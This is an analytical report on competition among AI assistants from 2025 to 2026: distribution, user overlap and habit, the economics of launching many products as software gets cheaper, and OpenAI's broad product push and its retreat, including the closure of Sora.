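Claude has no platform. Its growth came in two bursts. Political news contributed to the first: in early 2026 OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, while Anthropic turned down a partnership with it. Huang reports that ChatGPT's American uninstalls peaked at about 200% above the app's average in the week of March 9 to 15, and that many of those users seem to have moved to Claude. Visits to Claude's website rose 111% from February to March. The second burst was in October, when visits rose 24% after Anthropic released three new models in just over two weeks.

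Anthropic, which had no distribution channel of its own, also bought some reach through advertising. Its Super Bowl advertisements in February raised Claude's daily users by 11%, and in the first quarter it spent about 13 times as much on US advertising as it had a year earlier. By August, though, Claude's US daily app users were 12.4% below their June peak.

#### Weighing the evidence

Nobody has run an experiment on assistants like the one in which researchers paid people to try Bing, so these conclusions rest on the timing of events. The cases suggest that a distribution channel gets people to try an assistant, but that they keep using it only if they like it. Internet Explorer and Alexa followed much the same pattern.

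These shares may still understate the effect of distribution, because they leave out Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Google's AI Mode, where distribution is strongest. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* cites Similarweb's estimate that AI Overviews now appear on nearly four in ten American searches, and reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google. If people increasingly get answers from Google without opening Gemini, Google could be winning in a way that assistant rankings don't measure.

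### How many people use more than one assistant

Which assistant is the default matters more because most people seem to rely on just one. Moore and Moore report that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider. In Yipit's data, 9% of consumers paid for more than one subscription among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. As investors, Moore and Moore have an interest in how the market looks, but newer figures from Apptopia are consistent with theirs. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of Americans who used assistant apps used only one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more.

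That count includes an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. Including apps opened only once shows much more overlap. Pew's question about which chatbots people "ever use" is looser still, and the average is a little over two chatbots per user. Many people have tried several assistants and settled on one. Apptopia's figures cover only phone apps, so someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Copilot on a work computer isn't counted as using both.

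Apptopia also compared the time people spent in each app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second assistant, for four pairs of apps. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT afterwards, averaging 24.9 minutes a day there and 26.1 in Claude. Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT, and Grok users who downloaded either one, kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. People may download a second assistant during a busy period for AI use, which would raise the time spent in both. Even so, the results are little evidence that trying a rival usually leads people to leave.

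Few people regularly use more than one assistant, which also limits how much of the fall in ChatGPT's share double counting can explain. Even if everyone in Apptopia's sample used ChatGPT, counting their other assistants would lower its share of the summed audiences only to about 85%. Overlap probably explains more of the fall on Sensor Tower's broader monthly measure, which includes people who opened an app just once. Still, some people must have chosen Gemini or Claude without ever using ChatGPT regularly.

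### Whether the lead can last

The independent technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *How will OpenAI compete?*, written in early 2026, that OpenAI has no lasting advantage. ChatGPT had between 800 and 900 million weekly users at the time.

Evans first argues that about half a dozen organisations make leading models of nearly equal ability, and that they overtake one another every few weeks. He knows of nothing that would give one of them a lead the others could never close. Earlier technology giants had a network effect, in which each new user made the product more valuable to the others. Windows, for example, attracted developers because it had many users, and their programs attracted more users. Chatbots have no equivalent so far. Evans allows that this could change if models learned continuously from their users, or if one firm had data that the rest could not get.

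He also notes that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying, and that 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of less than three a day. He describes ChatGPT's usage as "a mile wide but an inch deep". He says people who use a chatbot that lightly don't notice the differences between models or benefit much from features such as memory, which stores details about the user for later conversations.

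Evans argues that when products are hard to tell apart, companies compete on brand and distribution, and that Google and Meta have more distribution than OpenAI. He compares ChatGPT with Netscape, the early web browser that lost to Internet Explorer after Microsoft bundled it with Windows. Browsers and chatbots are both little more than an input box and an output box, so there are few ways to make one stand out. The comparison is less discouraging for OpenAI in one respect, because although Microsoft won the browser market, other companies made the money by building websites and services on top of it. Evans also expects the most valuable AI products to be something other than chatbots, though he sees no reason why OpenAI in particular should invent them.

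OpenAI has responded by trying to become a platform that other companies build on. Evans doubts this would lock anyone in, because people using an app don't know or care which company's model it runs on, and a developer who builds a service for ChatGPT can build the same service for Gemini with little extra work.

#### The case for habit

ChatGPT's users appear much more attached to it than its rivals' users are to theirs. According to Yipit data reported by Moore and Moore, 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it on a typical day in late 2025, compared with 21% of Gemini's, and half of its desktop users were still using it after 12 months, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. In 2026 people spent about 215 minutes a month in ChatGPT, roughly twice as long as in Gemini or Claude, according to Huang. Apptopia's early 2026 data put ChatGPT's churn rate at 25%, the lowest of any major assistant.

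Evans's figure of 1,000 messages also understates how heavily people used ChatGPT. Its weekly audience more than doubled between January and October 2025, so many of the people counted had only a few months to send that many. Evans says that usage probably grew over the year.

Brand is harder to measure, but nearly nine in ten American chatbot users have used ChatGPT, while Copilot and Meta AI each reach about a third or fewer, despite being built into products people already have. Thompson made a similar point about Google in 2025, when he wrote that consumers thought mainly of ChatGPT.

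Stored personal history is the defence that should strengthen with time, because users lose more by switching as their conversations accumulate. Evans accepts that memory makes people less likely to leave but says that it is not a network effect. Someone with three years of conversations in ChatGPT would lose something by moving to Gemini, but a neighbour with none gains nothing from that history and can choose whichever assistant looks best today. Memory can therefore help OpenAI keep its existing users, but it doesn't help win new ones. It would also be less effective at keeping existing users if rivals made it easy to import their history.

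Events since Evans wrote support parts of both arguments. ChatGPT's web traffic held steady for a year while all the growth went elsewhere, as one would expect if habit keeps existing users but does little to attract others. The uninstalls in March 2026 showed that some people could leave within days when they had a reason. Evans also wrote that Anthropic had almost no consumer awareness, but within months one in six of the Americans who open an assistant app each day were using Claude. Early leads may be as fragile as he says, but things other than distribution can also end them.

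About 43% of American mobile phone users had never used an assistant app by July 2026, according to Apptopia, so a large part of the market is still open to all of these companies. These people have no habits or stored history tying them to one assistant, and many will probably first encounter one in a phone, a search page or a messaging app. ChatGPT's lead is already narrower among older Americans. In Pew's survey, 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT and 17% used Copilot, compared with 19% and 10% of those aged 65 and over.

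## Why cheaper building favours launching many products

People who have never used an AI assistant may first use AI through another kind of product, and nobody yet knows what kind. A firm that agrees with Evans that chatbots won't be the most valuable AI products, but doesn't know what will be, may turn to broad launching, which means releasing many products at once or in quick succession, keeping the few that succeed and closing the rest. The case for doing this now is that AI has made software cheap to build.

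Suppose each product a firm launches has a 2% chance of becoming a hit worth $30 million, and otherwise earns nothing. The average launch is then worth 2% of $30 million, or $0.6 million. If each product costs $1 million to build, the firm loses an average of $0.4 million per launch, and launching more products adds to the loss. If AI cuts the cost to $0.1 million, the firm makes an average of $0.5 million per launch, even though the chance of success is unchanged.

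Even when launches are cheap, a firm that makes only a few will probably not get a hit. The chance of at least one hit in n launches is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 18% for 10 launches and 87% for 100. Ten launches cost $1 million, while 100 cost $10 million and produce two hits on average, worth $60 million.

The 2% is invented, but companies that test their ideas carefully do find that most fail. The online clothing retailer Stitch Fix collected some of their published figures in *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021). Microsoft said that a third of its ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. Booking.com said nine out of ten failed to improve its metrics, and Google reported a failure rate as high as 96.1%. Many of these ideas were changes to existing products, and a whole new product probably fails more often.

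### Running trials in parallel

The economist Richard Nelson worked out much of this reasoning for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

Nelson illustrated the point in 1961 with a new fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the numbers. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one, if there is one. The last column below adds $1 million for each month of the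 programme, which is the value Nelson put on delay.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes is faster than building one and also cheaper, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. With delay included, three is the best number. If each prototype cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the best number would be seven. That is much less than a tenfold increase, because each extra prototype is less likely to be the only good one.

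Scherer objects that Nelson considered only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could build one, and start another only if the first disappointed. Building up to three prototypes one after another costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the total is about $146 million, so building three at once is still better. Building them one after another would be better if delay cost less than about $0.5 million a month.

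How much a firm loses by delaying a product launch depends mostly on how close its rivals are. A firm with no close rival can launch one product, learn from it if it fails, and try again. A firm in a race has more reason to launch several products at once, though not all of them. In Scherer's simulations, spreading trials over two rounds earned substantially more than running them all in one, and a third or fourth round added little.

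### What investors did when the cloud made trials cheap

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, saw a similar fall in the cost of trying new ideas after 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet. Until then, a software company could spend millions of dollars getting its first product to customers, according to the Tuck School of Business paper *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2017).

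*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compared investments in the sectors that gained most from the cloud, such as online shops and social networks, with investments in other sectors, before and after the cloud arrived. In the cloud sectors, startups' first funding rounds shrank by 20%, and venture firms made nearly twice as many new investments a year. Investors also took fewer board seats and abandoned more startups after the first round. People in the industry call this approach "spray and pray".

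More of the startups failed. To check whether investors were now simply backing worse companies, the researchers looked at startups that raised a second round. These startups' value rose nearly 20% more between rounds than that of similar startups in other sectors. One would expect this of long shots, since good early results change investors' opinion of a long shot far more than of a safe bet. But valuations are investors' guesses about the future, and two of the three researchers had invested in a venture firm that supplied some of the data.

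The cloud made it cheaper to find out whether an idea worked, but not to run a large company. Startups that lasted three years or more raised as much money in total as before. Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, kept its users' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own because renting had become more expensive than owning.

A venture firm can also abandon a failure more easily than Google or Meta can. Few people know who invested in a startup that closed, but Google and Meta usually put their names on their products.

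### When many rough tests beat a few careful ones

A firm with many ideas also has to decide how much to test each one. An A/B test shows a new version of a product to a random group of users and compares them with users who have the old version. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, asked how a firm should divide a limited number of users among these tests.

Whether a firm should run a few large tests or many small ones depends on where the gains come from. If most come from ordinary improvements, the firm should run a few large tests, because a small test is too noisy to change its mind. If most come from rare and very large successes, the firm should spread its users over many ideas, because even a small test will reveal such a success. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes the extremes. The best plan splits users equally across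 all the ideas when there are enough very large successes, and puts everyone in one test when there are too few and the firm has few users.

Whether small or large tests are best depends on how quickly large effects become rarer. Suppose the share of ideas with an effect larger than x is roughly proportional to 1/x^α. If α is 4, effects twice as large are 16 times rarer. If α is 1.15, they are only about 2.2 times rarer, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Under the researchers' assumptions, small tests are best when α is below 3 and large tests are best when it is above 3.

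They estimated α from roughly 1,500 tests on Bing. An early draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), puts it at 1.15 for Bing's main short-term measure of whether searches succeed. The average test had about 20 million users, and they calculated that tests with 1 to 5 million would have captured a large part of the value. Running 20% more tests with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by 18.5%. According to Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*, a later version lowered that figure to 17% and found that the best 2% of ideas had produced 74.8% of the gains.

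This is good evidence for trying many ideas, but it comes from features of a single product. The researchers assume that gains add up, so two good features are worth the sum of their values. Two new apps that compete for the same users are together worth less than that sum.

The result was different for the measures Bing's engineers care about most, which track long-run use of Bing. For these, α was about 4, and the researchers wrote that tests on some of them "should stay big". A firm that wants to become the default assistant needs people to keep coming back, so a short, small trial may measure the wrong thing.

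### When every launch chases the same prize

In the example at the start, each launch could win its own $30 million. Suppose instead that all the launches compete for a single $30 million prize, which goes to the first hit. A new launch then adds value only if all the earlier ones fail. After n earlier launches, its expected value is 0.6 × 0.98^n million dollars, which is $0.6 million for the first launch and about $0.22 million for the fifty-first. If each launch costs $0.1 million, the first 89 are worth making.

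AI doesn't cut every cost of a launch. The firm still has to promote the product, answer users' complaints and pay for compute (the computing power that runs its AI models), and managers have to give the product their attention. If these costs come to $0.3 million, a launch costs $0.4 million in total and only 21 launches are worth making. If each launch had its own prize, every launch would still be worth making at this cost, with an average profit of $0.2 million.

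| One shared prize of $30 million | $0.1 million per launch | $0.4 million per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launches worth making | 89 | 21 |
| Chance of at least one hit | 83% | 35% |
| Expected profit | $16.1 million | $2.0 million |

Once those other costs are included, further savings on building matter much less. Even if AI made building free, the number of launches worth making would rise only from 21 to 35. Cheaper promotion would help as much as cheaper building, and a platform firm can promote a new app inside the apps it already owns.

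A firm could also launch products one at a time and stop at the first hit. It would need 50 launches on average, and could expect to earn $25 million if each launch costs $0.1 million, or $10 million if each costs $0.4 million. Both figures are well above those in the table, but at one launch a month the firm would wait more than four years on average for a hit.

Rivals can build more cheaply too. If several firms want the same prize, 89 launches maximise their combined profit. But each firm also gains by taking the prize from a rival, which adds nothing to the total. Suppose each launch belongs to a different firm and, if several succeed, one chosen at random wins the whole prize. Firms then keep entering as long as the average launch at least breaks even. That allows 299 launches at $0.1 million each or 44 at $0.4 million, which leaves almost no profit.

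Most markets lie between separate prizes and a single one. Scherer simulated this with random throws at a dartboard with 100 payoffs, a few of them very large, where a second hit on the same payoff earned nothing. About 36 of 100 throws were duplicates. The average payoff was about $7,000, and at least 100 throws were worth making when each cost $4,000 or less. At $6,000 the best number was around 50, though the results were erratic because they depended heavily on a few large payoffs. Scherer notes that a single organisation may favour similar approaches in all its trials, which would produce more duplicates.

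### What the example leaves out

The example includes only the money spent on a failed launch, but a failure can also damage the firm's main product. Suppose the main product earns $1 billion a year and each launch has a 1% chance of driving away 1% of that revenue. The expected loss is $0.1 million per launch, as much as the building cost. The bad publicity over the Meta AI app's public feed was this kind of trouble.

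Closing products may also make people less willing to try the next one. Google shut its game-streaming service, Stadia, in January 2023, a little over three years after launching it, and refunded customers for their games. Anyone who lost saved progress there has a reason to hesitate before relying on another new Google service. At $0.4 million each, launches pay only if the chance of a hit is at least 1.33%, so broad launching would stop paying if a reputation for closing things lowered that chance from 2% to 1.3%. The size of this effect is hard to measure, but a firm that launches broadly closes nearly everything it makes, so even a small effect per closure could add up.

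Managers' attention is also limited. Venture firms that made more investments took fewer board seats, and the "code red" took time away from OpenAI's other projects. OpenAI later closed some of its newer products.

#### Weak signals

A firm that launches many products has to judge from small trials which ones to keep. Suppose 20 of 1,000 launches are hits, and the trials correctly identify 80% of hits but also make 10% of failures look like hits. Then 16 hits and 98 failures pass the trials, so only 14% of the products that look promising are hits, and the firm closes four products that would have succeeded.

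In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) similarly point out that when a company tests thousands of features, some of the winners are good and others were just lucky. If the true effects of features have a fat-tailed distribution, the company should heavily discount small measured gains but can largely trust very large ones.

How strict the firm should be depends on what a feature costs to keep. The usual test is the t-statistic, the measured effect divided by its standard error, and the common threshold is about 2. In the researchers' example from Bing, a feature that costs nothing to keep is worth adopting with a t-statistic of just 0.47. If keeping it costs as much as a 0.01% improvement in quality is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39. New products need staff and servers for as long as they stay open, so the firm should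 probably keep only those with unmistakable early success.

Small experiments can also make a useless change look very effective. One published experiment found that rounding a button's corners raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) ran much larger tests and found little or no effect, as they report in *Power Analysis is Essential*.

#### Products that cost more as they succeed

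Ordinary software costs little more to run for a million people than for a thousand, so most of the revenue from a hit is profit. With an AI product, the firm pays for compute every time someone uses it. If a hit brings in $30 million from 10 million users and each user costs $2 in compute, the firm keeps only $10 million. The average launch is then worth $0.2 million instead of $0.6 million, so a firm that spends $0.4 million on each launch loses money on average. A product that makes long videos or works for hours in the background could cost far more than $2 per user. The firm may not notice the problem in a small trial because the total bill is still low.

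### How far building costs have fallen

The example assumes a tenfold fall in building costs, but the published figures are much more modest. In January 2026 Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI agents that write code. She said the heaviest users of AI coding tools had raised their output by 80% in a year (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026).

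If output per engineer rises 30%, each product takes 23% less engineering time, since 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77. The $1 million launch in the example would then cost $0.77 million, still more than the $0.6 million it is worth. With the 80% gain, it would cost about $0.56 million, so it would be worthwhile only if promotion, support and everything else together cost less than $0.04 million.

Meta didn't explain how it measures output. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how much development time it has saved, or how it checks the quality and security of code written with AI. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily lead to more finished products.

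In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected it to become "a lot easier to ship new apps". He named three recent apps as examples of AI speeding up development, but didn't say how much AI had contributed to each. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), expenses that quarter were 55% higher than a year earlier, and payments to other companies for using their AI models were one of the main causes. Meta didn't say how much of that was for coding, but some of what it saves on engineers' time probably goes to its AI suppliers.

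Studies from outside Meta also found gains well short of tenfold, and sometimes none. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers, including some at Microsoft. Developers who could use an AI tool that suggested code completed 26% more tasks. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the tool.

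METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on the tasks where METR allowed them to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a second trial with newer tools, which METR reported on in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. Some developers refused to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, so this trial probably missed the work where AI helped most.

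Coding agents have improved a great deal since these trials, so the savings today are probably larger. They are also likely to be larger for a new app than for the mature projects in METR's trial, because a new app has no existing code to understand.

For the largest firms, a product's absolute cost may matter less than its cost relative to their spending on AI models. The writer Paul Ford argues in Ftrain's *The AI Behemoths Go Horizontal* that everything else is cheap next to developing a model, so OpenAI can assign 30 people to build a web browser. Meta expected capital expenditures of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Thirty people working for a year would cost several million dollars, a tiny fraction of that budget but far more than the $0.1 million in the example. A firm that can easily afford a failure may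 go ahead with launches that lose money on average.

The clearest sign that building has become easier is the growth in new apps. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, estimated that developers released about 60% more new apps worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and about 80% more in Apple's store. AI coding tools are the most likely explanation, although the count doesn't show which developers used them.

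### Whether more launches have produced more hits

More new apps don't necessarily mean more hits, because people have no more time to spend on apps than before. Venture capital is an encouraging precedent, since startups that survived the spray-and-pray years were worth more than earlier survivors. But those startups had many different founders, whose ideas probably overlapped less than those of one company's product teams.

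Few of Meta's earlier separate apps lasted, according to Channel Insider. The notable exception is Threads, a social network for short posts that now has 500 million monthly users. Meta released it in July 2023, before coding agents were in wide use, so cheap building can't explain its success. Distribution is a better explanation, since people could join with their Instagram accounts, and Zuckerberg credits Meta's recommendation systems with bringing Threads to people who would find it interesting. He plans to promote the company's new apps in the same way.

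It will take a long time to tell whether the strategy works, because even a sound one would produce long runs of failures. If each had a 2% chance of success, the three apps that Zuckerberg named in July would all fail 94% of the time. At those odds, a firm would need about 150 launches to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

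## OpenAI's wide product range and its retreat, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 OpenAI tried something close to broad launching, but with about ten projects rather than 150, several of them expensive. Within about a year it released or announced a video app, a web browser, a checkout inside ChatGPT, a health service, a jobs platform and a hardware device. In March 2026 its leaders decided they were attempting too much, and over the next few months they closed, paused or merged many of these projects.

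### What OpenAI launched beyond the chat window

Most of the table's dates come from *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026), an inventory from April 2026. The table also includes later events.

| Project | Start | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Restarted January 2025 | Under way in August 2026 |
| Hardware device | Announced May 2025 | In development, with no sales before February 2027 |
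| Jobs platform | Announced September 2025 | In development in April 2026, due by the middle of the year |
| Instant Checkout | Launched September 2025 | Closed March 2026 |
| Sora video app | Launched September 30, 2025 | Closure announced March 24, 2026; app due to close April 26 |
| Atlas browser | Launched October 2025 | Due to close August 9, 2026, with browsing moved into the ChatGPT desktop app |
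| Adult mode | Announced late 2025 | Paused indefinitely in March 2026 |
| ChatGPT Health | Announced January 2026 | Active in April 2026 |

The device is probably the most expensive of these bets. OpenAI paid more than $6 billion, mostly in unvested stock, for the company of Jony Ive, who led the iPhone's design, according to a Forbes article that appeared in QOSHE's *The OpenAI Graveyard* (2026). Rumage cites a report that 200 engineers were working on a smart speaker, smart glasses and a smart lamp. The device will not go on sale before February 2027, according to court filings described in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

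Instant Checkout let people buy from Walmart, Etsy sellers and Shopify stores without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI found handling other companies' transactions harder than it expected and dropped the feature after six months. ChatGPT still finds and compares products, but retailers now take the payment themselves, some through their own apps inside ChatGPT.

ChatGPT Health connects a person's medical records and fitness data to the assistant so its answers can take them into account. The jobs platform would match employers with workers who know how to use AI. Adult mode would have allowed erotic conversations for verified adults, but OpenAI's own advisers objected. OpenAI also worked on a social network but had abandoned it by April 2026, when Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, discussed it in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*.

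### The case its leaders made for breadth

Altman had been an investor before he ran OpenAI, and he described the 2025 approach as "betting on a series of start-ups" inside the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Grzybowski's *OpenAI*. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) soon after Sora's launch, he said that a good research culture is more like a firm that makes very early investments in founders than like a product company. He was talking about research, but the same reasoning applies to products, where a company would back many ideas at low cost and expect most to fail.

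Altman also had reasons specific to Sora. He thought models that could simulate the physical world would matter more to general AI than people expected. He wanted the public to see how convincing AI video had become before it was everywhere, and he thought people should have some fun with the technology. He added that Sora would get only a small fraction of OpenAI's compute, and that research almost always got chips before products did when they ran short.

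Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, defended the range differently. In January 2026, a month after the "code red" had delayed several projects, she told Forbes that AI would transform everything, "and so we don't really think of these as completely separate bets". Brockman had made a related comparison between OpenAI's model, which its products share, and Disney's Mickey Mouse, which appears in films, theme parks and a streaming service.

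These two defences assume different things about how the projects relate to each other. A venture firm can tolerate failures because its startups are separate, so one company's collapse leaves the others with their money and staff. OpenAI's projects shared chips and a small group of senior managers, so a struggling product could slow down a successful one. Simo's argument requires the projects to have enough in common that each makes the others cheaper or better. That was true of some of them, such as a shopping feature and a health feature, which can both run on the model behind ChatGPT.

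It was much less true of Sora. In Kantrowitz's spring 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and that developing both branches was too hard with limited compute. OpenAI kept its image generator, which is also visual and very popular, because it uses the GPT architecture.

### Sora, from launch to closure

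OpenAI had shown its first Sora model in early 2024. The Sora app, released on September 30, 2025, combined a video generator with a feed like TikTok's. People could put themselves into a clip by uploading a picture of their face. The app was available only by invitation and on iPhones, yet it reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT, and topped Apple's App Store.

Total Sora downloads rose from 2.5 million in October to 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to Appfigures estimates in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts the February figure at about 1 million. iPhone downloads fell from nearly 2.7 million by the end of October to 1.9 million in November, according to Sherwood News, which also uses Appfigures data. The total rose in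 November only because OpenAI released the Android version that month, which added 1.4 million.

The app was also losing existing users. It peaked at about a million daily users and then fell below 500,000, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Kotaku.

#### What it cost to run

The same account says Sora was losing about $1 million a day. Sacra estimates $15 million a day, assuming each ten-second clip cost about $1.30 and took 40 minutes of chip time. At that price, $15 million would pay for 11.5 million clips a day, or more than 11 for each daily user at the peak. That seems too many, even allowing for people who used Sora through its website or other companies' software. The $1 million figure is easier to believe, since it would pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or one or two per daily user after the decline. The higher estimate dates from late 2025, when the app was busier,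 but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

Even the lower figure, $1 million a day, was a large loss for a product with 500,000 daily users, since it came to $2 per user per day.

The lower figure, however, comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of the $50 billion that, according to ThePrint, OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. At $15 million a day, Sora would have taken 11%.

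If the lower figure is right, the loss alone is a weak explanation for closing Sora. A better one is the opportunity cost, meaning what OpenAI could have earned by using the chips for something else. Sacra's estimate implies that an hour of chip time cost about $2. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that OpenAI could have earned $6 by using that hour for Codex, its coding agent, because business customers were waiting for capacity. A clip that took 40 minutes of chip time would then have cost OpenAI $4 in lost revenue, compared with $1.30 for the chips themselves. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, also attributes the closure to the fact that chips making Sora clips were unavailable for Codex and business products. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also saved compute by cancelling training runs for new video models.

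#### Disney and the closure

Sora also drew complaints of copyright infringement from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, and the estates of dead celebrities objected to videos of them. OpenAI responded by licensing characters. In December 2025 it announced a deal in which Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let Sora users make videos with more than 200 Disney characters.

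In early February Simo said OpenAI was "excited about what we're seeing" from Sora, according to Heath. In mid-March the company still planned to bring video into ChatGPT. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* notes that on March 23 OpenAI published a guide to using Sora safely. The next day it announced that it would close the app and drop the plan for video in ChatGPT. The Disney deal ended before any money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The research team stayed to work on simulating the physical world for robots.

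OpenAI gave outside developers longer to adjust, scheduling their access to the model to end on September 24, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, left in April on the same day as Kevin Weil. The company was splitting Weil's OpenAI for Science team among other research groups.

### The reversal of March 2026

Simo had announced the change of direction to staff about two weeks before the closure. She told employees to concentrate on coding and business customers, and said that spreading the company's work so widely had slowed it down and lowered quality. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said. The Wall Street Journal reported the remark, and Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* repeats it.

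According to CTech's *Code red*, former and current employees told the Journal that managers moved compute between teams at the last minute. They also said the Sora team sat in the research division although it was running one of the company's best-known consumer products.

#### Anthropic's narrower range

Simo called Anthropic's progress a "wake-up call". Anthropic had left out image and video generation and focused on Claude, the coding agent Claude Code, and Cowork, which does similar work for people who don't program. Businesses paid well for these tools. Anthropic's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from $9 billion at the end of January 2026 to $19 billion in March, compared with about $25 billion for OpenAI, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI’s Dead*. By late August it had passed $65 billion, while OpenAI's was about $40 billion, according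 to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), which cites an article in TIME.

The comparison with Anthropic is good evidence that selling to businesses was the faster way to grow, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's many products held it back, because the two companies differed in other ways. Anthropic gained customers from the dispute over military contracts, and it made a better coding tool when developers had just begun to pay for such tools. Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made mistakes in product direction and had also fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

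Explaining the coding gap, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had been getting the best scores in programming competitions, but the company had paid too little attention to real code, which is messy and full of old decisions. It became serious about this around the middle of 2025. Sora, Atlas and Instant Checkout came out a few months later, so they can't have caused the gap, though they may well have slowed OpenAI in closing it.

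#### Compute and the planned listing

According to Brockman, OpenAI could not have kept its whole product range even if every product had been promising. He said the company would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for people. He described the difficulty as "too much opportunity", since almost any sensible idea in the field now produces fairly good results, which makes it hard to choose between projects.

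OpenAI was also preparing to go public and filed confidentially for a US listing in June 2026. The Next Web reports that it expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 on $25 billion of revenue. Investors would have asked about Sora, a video app that lost money and attracted copyright complaints, and Axios argues that closing it removed a category of legal risk before the listing.

#### One app instead of three

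OpenAI replaced its wide range of products with a single desktop program combining ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas. It built the program on Codex, because a coding agent that can use files and other software can also do office work. Codex had more than two million weekly users by mid-March, about four times as many as in January. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, quotes its product lead saying the aim was to bring the agent to ChatGPT's users without making them choose between modes.

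In July OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, the resulting bundle, and set a closing date for Atlas. *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (Bonifacic, 2026) argues that the company changed its browsing strategy but did not give up on browsing. Atlas's features survived, and the new app has its own browser, which can log in to accounts and download files. Agents can also use a second browser on OpenAI's servers, according to *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026).

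However, OpenAI gave up the chance to have a browser that people used for everything, which would have been its own distribution channel with a search box it controlled. To become that browser, Atlas had to persuade people to replace Chrome or Safari, and few people change their default browser without a strong push. Using a browser inside ChatGPT is a much smaller change, but people will probably keep using Chrome or Safari for everything else.

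### What the failures are evidence of

Sora is strong evidence against launching many products when each needs scarce compute, because more users would have worsened the shortage. Ten times as many users making clips at the same rate would have required ten times the chips, when OpenAI didn't have enough for Codex.

Grzybowski adds that OpenAI had no profitable core product to pay for experiments, since ChatGPT was losing money too. A firm with large advertising profits could keep a product like Sora running for longer, though it would still have to decide whether its chips had a better use.

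The other closures are less informative about compute. Instant Checkout used hardly any to take payments, and it failed because working with retailers was difficult. Adult mode could have run on the existing chat models, but the objections and then the new priorities stopped it. Products like these need little compute but still use up managers' time and the company's reputation. OpenAI's record doesn't show what happens when a firm releases dozens of small apps that need little of either.

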